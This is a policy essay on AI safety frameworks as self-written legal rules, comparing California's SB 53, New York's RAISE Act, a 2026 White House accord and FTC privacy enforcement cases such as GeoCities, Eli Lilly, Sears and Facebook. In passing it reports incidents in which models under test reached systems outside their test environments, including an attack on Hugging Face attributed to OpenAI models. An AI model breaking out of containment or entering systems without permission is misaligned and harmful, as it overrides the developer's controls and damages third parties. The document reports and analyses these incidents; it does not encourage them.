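# When firms are bound only by their own published safety commitments

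## Safety frameworks and the laws that enforce them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do about the results. These dangers include helping someone make a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

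SB 53 lets a developer choose most of its framework's content and penalises the developer for departing from it. That makes the framework a self-written rule, one whose content the firm chooses and a public authority enforces. The usual alternative is a floor, a minimum that the law sets whatever the firm has written. Self-written rules are appealing in a field where testing methods go out of date within months, because the legislature does not have to know which tests work. The worry is that a firm penalised for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less, make its promises vaguer, or change them quietly. The issue is older than AI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has brought cases since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

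### What a framework contains

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the firm is to apply a set of safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection, and safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model.

As of May 2025, one commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed this sequence. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic's testers asked the model the kinds of questions an attacker would need answered, and compared how far people got on planning tasks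 with and without the model. If the results showed that a model had reached the threshold, or if Anthropic could not rule this out, it had to have two groups of safeguards in place. One group restricted use, for example through software that screens conversations for weapons-related content. The other protected the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

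Anthropic followed this sequence with Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model was over the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so as a precaution it released the model with the stronger safeguards. It described the tests in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.

Even a fairly specific commitment like this one leaves a lot to judgment. Someone at the company has to decide how much help is "significant", whether the testers drew out everything the model could do, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Frameworks usually name the people who make those decisions and set out how the company may amend the document.

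### From company policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No authority enforced these commitments, and some signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework.

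California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, whatever their own documents promised. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53, enacted a year later, has no equivalent requirement. In the Act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but complains of inconsistent and insufficient reporting. It adds that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care, but no section of the Act makes that care a duty.

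This pattern holds beyond California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The legal duty was therefore based on documents that firms wrote when nobody could penalise them for the contents. Firms may write these documents differently once they can be penalised, depending largely on the statute's wording.

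### What SB 53 requires

The Act applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The Act requires a framework only from *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

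The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the legislature itself defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share value and information that a person could find elsewhere in much the same form.

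A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. The statute supplies the topics and the developer supplies the answers:

| Topic the framework must address | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| National, international and industry-consensus standards | Which to adopt, and how |
| Thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and how to assess them | Where each threshold lies and which tests to run |
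| Mitigations based on those assessments | Which safeguards follow from which results |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Who reviews, and what would stop a release |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Whom to bring in, for what, with how much access |
| Updating the framework | What triggers an update |
| Security of unreleased model weights | How strong the protection is |
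| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | The procedure |
| Internal governance | Who makes sure the rest happens |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models | How to assess and limit them |

The Act requires a framework to describe "how the large frontier developer approaches" each topic. Read literally, this would let a developer address the topic of third parties by writing that it rarely uses any. But the Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no protocols is arguably not a framework, and failure to publish a compliant document carries a penalty. The Act also directs courts to construe it liberally. California's Attorney General could therefore challenge an empty framework, though a thin one that touches every topic looks much harder to challenge.

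A large frontier developer helps to define some of its own statutory duties. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The framework must set out how the developer determines when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it specifies.

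Other duties bind a firm whatever its framework says. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing such incidents who report a violation of the Act to the Attorney General. These duties concern information, and none of them sets a level of safety that a model must meet.

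#### Statements, redactions and changes

The Act bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith" and was "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone does not excuse a careless claim. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its own framework by honest mistake has still failed to comply with it, although the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

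A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and may change them at any time. If a change is a "material modification", the developer must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The natural reading is that the 30 days run from the change, which would let a developer alter its practice before publishing. The Act does not define "material" or set a standard for how good the justification must be. It also does not require the developer to mark what changed from the previous version, and it does not forbid modifications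 that lower protection.

#### Penalties

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest firm in the category and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The total penalty could depend heavily on how a court counts violations, which the Act leaves open. A court might treat one missed test as a single violation, or as one for each model released without it.

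The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the Act, including a duty not to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they face no civil penalty under this clause for breaching them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Private plaintiffs must sue under another law, and some have. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit alleges a violation of California's computer access and fraud statute.

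### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was first designed separately from California's SB 53 but ended up close to it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the amended Act harmonizes directly with SB 53, with the same core requirements for published frameworks and incident reports. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, the Act also uses the same computing threshold and covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, shorter than California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison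 Foerster, puts the penalty cap at $1 million per violation, while the trade publication The Paypers gives that figure for a first violation.

The most important difference here is New York's new regulator. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and share enforcement with the attorney general, and Pozza and colleagues add that the office can make rules. If that power extends far enough and the office uses it, the office might specify some of what California leaves to developers. Illinois has since passed a third law, and George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center treats the three laws as a complete set because the Illinois law adds audits.

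### The federal accord of 2026

The federal government has no counterpart to these statutes, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Duball calls the pact the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord followed a series of incidents in which models under test at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached systems outside their test environments.

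The text is very short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it calls for:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
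- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the same January date, in the White House's words, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

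Nothing enforces the accord. It creates no regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as formalizing self-regulation while keeping a tougher federal regime possible.

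The task force can apply political pressure. When it started work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the FTC, the agency with the longest record of holding companies to their public promises, helps to lead it. But Duball observed that Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

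A second federal instrument is also voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a 30-day window in which national security agencies could examine the most cyber-capable models early. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not release it. Outsiders therefore could not compare a developer's conduct with the framework.

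The accord could still acquire legal force through California's SB 53. None of the accord's four layers calls for a published framework, but SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish such practices. If a company wrote the accord's external audit into its framework, state law would require it to undergo that audit, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty if the audit never took place. SB 53 would not require the audit if the company left it out of its framework, though a materially misleading public claim to have had one could still violate the Act's ban on false statements.

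## What it means to be bound by one's own words

Suppose an AI developer announces that an outside laboratory will test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases a model that no outside laboratory has tested. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on the legal status of the announcement. It could be a promise backed only by the developer's reputation, a statement that an authority can punish if it is deceptive, or a rule that the developer wrote for itself and is legally required to follow. If the legislature has itself required outside testing, that requirement is a legal minimum, and releasing the untested model breaks the law whether or not the developer announced anything.

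| Legal status | What counts as a breach | Who can act | How the firm can avoid liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise backed only by reputation | Failing to do what it promised | Anyone can criticise, nobody can penalise | It has no legal liability to avoid |
| Statement subject to deception law | Being likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The FTC, and states under their own laws | Make the words match the practice, or say less |
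| Self-written rule | Departing from the published rule | The authority named in the statute | Follow the rule, amend it first, or write an easier one |
| Floor | Falling below the legal minimum | Whoever the statute empowers | Meet the minimum |

The same words can be both a voluntary pledge and a claim to customers. There was no one to enforce the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed in Seoul, but a company that repeated them to its customers while ignoring them might still have deceived those customers.

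Under both deception law and self-written rules, an authority compares a firm's words with its conduct, but openly admitting a shortfall has different consequences under each. If the developer announces that it has dropped the outside tests, new customers are no longer misled, so there is little basis left for a deception claim, though customers who relied on the earlier announcement may still have a grievance. Under a self-written rule, the developer has to carry out the tests, and admitting that it skipped them would only help to prove the breach. SB 53 does let a developer amend its framework, however, so the duty lasts only as long as the framework includes the commitment to test.

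### How privacy policies became enforceable

The FTC's authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (1983) explained what it means by deception in a policy statement addressed to Congress. It looks for three elements:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
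2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. A seller of Danish pastry is not liable because a few people think all of it comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.
3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and also claims that significantly involve health or safety.

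The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously, as well as honest opinions whose source and limits consumers understand.

When companies began posting privacy policies on their websites, the United States had no general privacy law, and even in 2014 no federal statute directly protected the data that merchants such as Macy's and Amazon collected. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog found barely a handful of cases that tried to enforce the policies through contract law, although it looked like the obvious way to do so. In one, a court dismissed a contract claim against Northwest Airlines, reasoning that broad statements of company policy do not usually create contracts.

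The FTC did not need a contract to hold websites to their privacy policies. A website's policy on using personal data is a representation to consumers, and it is likely to mislead them if the website does something else. *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, an account of the agency's powers, points out that private litigants cannot enforce the FTC Act, so only public authorities can use this route. Outsiders can still ask the FTC to investigate, and advocacy groups have done so in some of the best-known cases.

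#### GeoCities

The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages for more than two million members. According to the FTC, GeoCities told new members that it would use the information on their sign-up forms only to provide the offers they had asked for, and that it would not release optional details, such as income and marital status, without permission. The FTC alleged that outside marketers received the information anyway and used it to send members other solicitations. It also alleged that third parties ran a children's club that GeoCities claimed to run itself, and that these third parties collected and kept the children's data.

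GeoCities settled without admitting a violation. The order barred it from misrepresenting why it collected data, but the other terms required more than keeping its original promises. GeoCities had to post a prominent notice explaining what data it collected, why, who would receive it, and how members could inspect and remove it. It had to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children aged 12 and under. It also had to offer to delete existing members' data and ask the third parties that had received the data to delete it too.

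#### Eli Lilly

Eli Lilly, the maker of the antidepressant Prozac, ran an email service that reminded people to take or refill their medication. In June 2001 an employee emailed all 669 subscribers to announce that the service was ending, and put every address in the "To:" line. Each subscriber could see everyone else's address.

Lilly's privacy policies contained only general assurances, such as a statement that the company respected its visitors' privacy. The FTC read them as a claim that Lilly took appropriate steps to protect confidential information, and alleged that this claim was deceptive. Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee, who had never built such a program, and nobody had tested the program internally before the message went out. These failures also violated several of Lilly's own written security procedures.

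The 2002 settlement required Lilly to put specific staff in charge of a security programme, identify foreseeable risks, have qualified people review the programme in writing every year, and adjust it based on their findings. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that had petitioned the FTC to investigate, described the case as the agency's first over an unintentional breach of a website's privacy policy. It also wanted a fine and compensation for the subscribers. A group of states later reached their own settlement, which ClickZ's *States Settle With Eli Lilly on Data Gaffe* described as expanding on the FTC's 20-year order.

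The Lilly case suggests that vague wording protects a company less than it might hope, at least where the FTC can compare the wording with what a careful company would do. But Lilly never challenged the FTC's interpretation in court, and few other companies have done so in their own cases. Solove and Hartzog found that nearly all FTC privacy cases end in settlement, so there are hardly any judicial decisions. They argue that the settlements work like a body of common law because company lawyers study them closely, and that the FTC has used them to develop some baseline protections that do not depend on what a company promised. If they are right, deception law has moved some way towards setting minimum standards.

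### Sears and the fine print

Between April 2007 and January 2008, Sears invited some visitors to its websites to join an online community and install what it called research software. In the invitation email, Sears said the software would track their "online browsing", and it paid $10 to members who kept the software for at least 30 days. According to the FTC, the software also recorded information from secure sessions, including online bank statements and drug prescription records, and some computer activity unrelated to the internet.

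Sears had disclosed all this, but only in a long licence agreement near the end of registration. Fang (2010), in *The Death of the Privacy Policy?*, reports that the agreement appeared in a box that displayed ten lines at a time, and the description of the tracking began at about the 75th line. The FTC charged Sears with deception anyway. Under the settlement, Sears had to stop collecting data from these customers and destroy what it had collected. If it offered tracking software again, it had to explain, before installation and separately from any licence agreement, what the software would record.

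The case surprised lawyers. One argued that people who accept money to have their online activities tracked can reasonably expect tracking, and that earlier deception cases had involved express false statements in a privacy policy. Fang defends the FTC's reasoning that the software collected so much sensitive information that describing it as "online browsing" was misleading, even though a full account came later. Under the 1983 policy statement, fine print may not correct a misleading claim, and a seller can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before buying.

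By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not rely on an accurate paragraph deep in its safety framework to correct a misleading launch announcement. But materiality would be harder to argue. Before installing a program, most people would want to know that it reads their bank statements, whereas it is less clear that a subscriber would choose a different chatbot on learning that the developer had skipped a test for weapons knowledge. The FTC might overcome this difficulty with its presumption that express claims are material. SB 53 avoids the difficulty because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not depend on consumers' choices.

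### Why a first violation is usually cheap

GeoCities and Lilly paid no fine because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first act of deception. In its overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) describes three main situations in which it can ask a court for civil penalties under the FTC Act's consumer protection provisions:

- The company has violated a final FTC order against it.
- The company has violated one of the FTC's trade regulation rules, and knew or should have known that the rule prohibited what it did.
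- The FTC has already ruled, in a litigated case against someone else, that the practice is unfair or deceptive, and the company actually knew that the practice was unlawful.

A company that breaks its own privacy policy for the first time will rarely be in any of these situations. The FTC also weakens its own position by habitually settling cases, because a settlement with one company does not count as a litigated ruling that the agency can use against the next.

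The FTC has sometimes recovered money in other ways. Fang mentions Gateway Learning, which rented out customer data despite its privacy policy and had to give up the $4,608 it had earned. But IAPP's *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017), published by an association of privacy professionals, quotes Solove and Hartzog's finding that in most cases companies pay nothing. The Supreme Court has since ruled that the FTC cannot obtain restitution or a company's unlawful gains under the provision that lets it go straight to court for an injunction, according to Justia's summary of *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The FTC can still seek compensation for consumers after an administrative case, but it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

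Most companies therefore face a consent order before they face a penalty. The company agrees to terms without admitting liability, and the FTC publishes them for comment. If the FTC then makes the order final, the terms have the force of law and each violation can bring a civil penalty. The maximum was $11,000 per violation when GeoCities and Lilly settled. It is $53,088 for penalties assessed after January 17, 2025, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The total can grow very large if a court counts each affected user as a separate violation.

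#### Facebook's order and its penalty

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking many privacy promises. Facebook had said it would not share personal information with advertisers, but it did. It had told users they could limit their information to friends, but apps their friends used could still obtain it. In December 2009, without warning users, it had made public some information they might have set as private, such as their lists of friends.

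The order became final in August 2012. It contained no monetary penalty, as Orrick's *FTC Finalizes Privacy Settlement with Facebook* (2012) notes. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information, so any new deception about this could now bring a penalty. Facebook also had to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy preferences, maintain a comprehensive privacy programme, and have independent auditors assess it every two years for 20 years. These duties would bind Facebook even if it deleted every privacy promise on its site, so in effect the order set a minimum standard for a single company.

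In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had kept sharing the data of users' friends with app developers, even when those friends had chosen more restrictive settings. Four months after the 2012 order became final, Facebook removed a disclosure about this sharing from a central settings page. According to *Business Takeaways from the FTC $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook* (2019), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, five of the six counts rested on the 2012 order. Without the order, the same conduct might have led only to a first settlement with no fine.

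It is debatable how much the order achieved in the meantime. *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, published by EPIC, an advocacy group whose complaints helped start the original case, says that the FTC did not charge Facebook with a single violation from 2012 to 2018, despite numerous complaints. The outside audits had not stopped the sharing either. In 2019 the FTC rewrote the audit terms to require the assessor to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did little about the company's unjust gains.

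Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty the first time a large developer departs from its own framework, without needing an earlier order against the developer.

### What the theorists wanted a regulator to add

Regulatory scholars discussed rules that companies write for themselves long before AI developers had frameworks, and the best-known proposals involved much more supervision than SB 53 provides. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite 1982) starts from the observation that companies can inspect themselves better than a government can. At the Australian subsidiary of one American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year and warned the staff in advance. Company inspectors could also use methods that officials could not, such as slipping understrength samples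 into a production run to see whether the laboratory staff noticed.

But a company that can inspect itself well may not want to, particularly when the results would cost it money. Braithwaite's proposal was meant to supply the missing motivation:

- The government compels each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances.
- An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, after citizens' groups and other interested parties have had a chance to comment.
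- The legislature sets minimum standards, and the agency may not approve rules that fall below them.
- The company establishes an independent inspection group. Its director must tell the agency whenever management overrules the group, and commits a crime by failing to do so.
- Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough, partly by looking at how many violators the company has disciplined.
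- The law punishes violations of the approved rules.

SB 53 has the first of these, and it has the last without the approval. Braithwaite thought the legislature's minimum could be demanding. A mining law, for instance, could require the agency to reject any company's rules that did not guarantee better safety than the existing statute. He also did not want every company to have the same rules, since an agency could ask more of firms that could comply more cheaply. Ayres and Braithwaite included a revised and expanded version of the proposal in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

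Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied a looser arrangement, in which rules require a firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them. Technology-based rules, which prescribe equipment or steps, and performance-based rules, which prescribe a result, apply at other stages of the firm's work. They argue that management-based rules can work well when firms differ a lot from one another and regulators have trouble measuring results. Both conditions hold for catastrophic risk from AI.

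Their example closest to a safety framework is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), a food safety system that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant identifies the hazards at every stage of processing and the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it, and plans what to do if a check fails. Much of this resembles a framework's capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the plant does not need government approval for its plan.

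Inspection makes HACCP stricter than a bare self-written rule. A plant must keep extensive records, and government inspectors can read them, take samples and make their own measurements. The plant violates the regulation if its plan does not meet the government's criteria or if it ships contaminated food. A lenient plan therefore does not protect a plant whose meat makes people ill. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call a government in this position a "meta-regulator", which directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately.

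A firm can be bound by its own rules even if nobody approved them in advance. Braithwaite relied on approval to keep out weak rules, while HACCP relies on inspection and a ban on contaminated products. HACCP's method would be hard to copy for AI because an inspector can test meat for bacteria, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model is safe.

### Four hard cases

A firm that publishes nothing faces little risk under deception law. The FTC accepts that leaving out useful information is not always deceptive, and how much a firm has to disclose depends largely on what it has claimed. An omission can still be deceptive, however. Fang reports that the FTC charged Zango and DirectRevenue with deception, though neither had violated a privacy policy, and that they gave up $3 million and $1.5 million respectively. Both had offered free software without adequately disclosing that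 it came with programs that tracked users and displayed advertising. The FTC can also act against an unfair practice when a firm has made no statement, but it has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer violates the law by failing to publish a framework.

A developer might promise only that a senior employee will read the test results before each release, and keep that promise. It would have followed its own rule, and it would have deceived nobody, provided it did not present this as rigorous oversight. Braithwaite's agency would have sent the rule back, and a food inspector could have found the equivalent plan inadequate. California's Attorney General would find the promise hard to challenge, like any thin framework that touches on every topic in SB 53. Of the four cases, this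 is where a self-written rule without outside approval or a minimum standard is weakest.

A broken promise hurts a firm's reputation only if someone notices, but deception law can apply even if no customer read the promise. The FTC asks whether a statement was *likely* to mislead, not whether a customer relied on it, and it presumes that express claims matter to consumers. The online toy shop Toysmart had said it would "never" share customer information, and the FTC took action when it offered its customer list for sale during bankruptcy. Fang's account of the case mentions no evidence that customers had read the policy. Taken together, Toysmart and Sears suggest that a promise in a document few people read can bind a company, while a warning in the same document may not protect it. This imbalance is defensible because the company wrote the document and is better placed than its customers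 to know what is in it.

The last case is a developer that becomes safer by breaking its own rule. Say its framework names a particular test for biological weapons knowledge, and its staff replace that test with a newer one that detects more. A deception case would be weak, because customers would probably have made the same choice had they known. The developer would meet a performance-based floor, but not a technology-based floor that prescribed the old test. Under SB 53, it has failed to comply with its own framework, however good its reasons, though the penalty ought to be small. The FTC cited Lilly's departures from its written security procedures in a case about whether its precautions were adequate, so a departure that improved security would have given the FTC little to cite. SB 53 instead makes following the written procedure the duty. A developer that expects to replace its tests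 often can avoid the problem by not naming them in its framework.

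## The incentive argument, premise by premise

The worry about self-written rules rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. The firm chooses the text of its framework.
2. A stricter or clearer text raises the chance that the firm will commit a breach someone can prove.
3. A proven breach is costly.
4. The firm loses little by promising less.

If all four premises hold, a firm that faces enforcement will write a weaker or vaguer text than it would have written otherwise.

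Strictness is how much a promise requires of the firm, and clarity is how easily an outsider can tell whether the firm kept it. "Two outside laboratories will test every model for a month before release" is strict and clear. "We will run one automated test before release" is just as clear but requires very little. "We will test rigorously" is unclear because it could describe a month of work or an afternoon.

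### The firm chooses the text

California's legislators knew they were leaving the content to developers. Shortly before SB 53 became law, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for what developers disclose, requiring them only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

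The Act's ten mandatory topics limit this choice somewhat. A developer cannot omit the security of its model weights or the risks of using its own models internally. A common list also makes frameworks easier to compare. If four developers name the laboratories that test their models and a fifth writes that it "may consult experts", anyone who compares the five documents will see the difference.

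But a thin paragraph on each topic might be enough to satisfy the list, so it does much more to stop firms from skipping topics than to stop them from making lenient commitments. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill but suggested that the law should also make developers give more detail about their tests and mitigations. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, in which firms choose how much to promise on the topics the law requires them to cover.

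### Strict and clear promises are easier to break

A firm that promises five tests for each model can breach its framework by missing any one of them. Clear wording makes a breach easier to prove, because California's Attorney General must show a court what the framework required and what the developer did. If the framework promised a test "at least 14 days before release", the court can settle the case by checking the dates, but if it promised testing "in a timely manner", the two sides could spend months arguing about what that meant.

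But firms also write clear rules for their own benefit. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the document as "an internal operating procedure" as well as a public commitment. Engineers deciding whether a model can ship need to know which test result would stop it. If the rule is vague, each team has to guess, and some will guess wrong. Staff may therefore break a clear rule less often than a vague one that requires the same amount of work.

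A firm can get much of this benefit by giving its staff an exact procedure and publishing a looser summary. SB 53 would penalise only departures from the published summary, provided it was substantial enough to count as a framework. Some risk would remain, since investigators can use internal rules too, as the FTC did against Eli Lilly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

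A clear rule can also be a bad one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led development of the policy's third version, says that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". An exact rule makes staff work on whatever it specifies, even after the danger lies elsewhere. A firm might therefore loosen the wording of its commitments for reasons unrelated to liability, so it is hard to infer a motive from the wording alone.

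### What a breach costs

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, and legislators lowered it to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given the state a regular way to find breaches. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If the fine is small and a breach is unlikely to be proved, a company has little reason to reword its commitments.

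Firms risk more than the fine, though, because SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, explicitly leaves every other legal remedy in place. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, expects that consumers could use developers' published disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices. She also thinks the law could change companies from the inside, because employees who complain to regulators now have whistleblower protections.

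The lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how large the other costs could be. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct at issue. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Even a short court-ordered pause in training could cost a developer of OpenAI's size far more than $1 million.

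Only some of these consequences give a firm a reason to weaken its promises. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. That accusation would be harder to make against a company that had promised less. But the nuisance claim alleges that OpenAI's conduct created a danger, and a modest safety framework would be no defence to it.

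The vetoed SB 1047 would also have based penalties on danger rather than on broken promises. According to the Assembly committee, a developer whose model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for repeat offences. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have been roughly $10 million or more. A developer could not have reduced that penalty by promising less, so the incentive argument applies only to costs that depend on the firm's published commitments.

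### What a firm loses by promising less

Strict promises can benefit the firm that makes them. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the developer that commits to outside testing. Researchers who worry about AI risk may want to work for a company that has constrained itself, and investors may take strict commitments as a sign that the company is less likely to cause a disaster. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that greater transparency can advance competition and public trust as well as accountability. Their report was the basis for much of SB 53.

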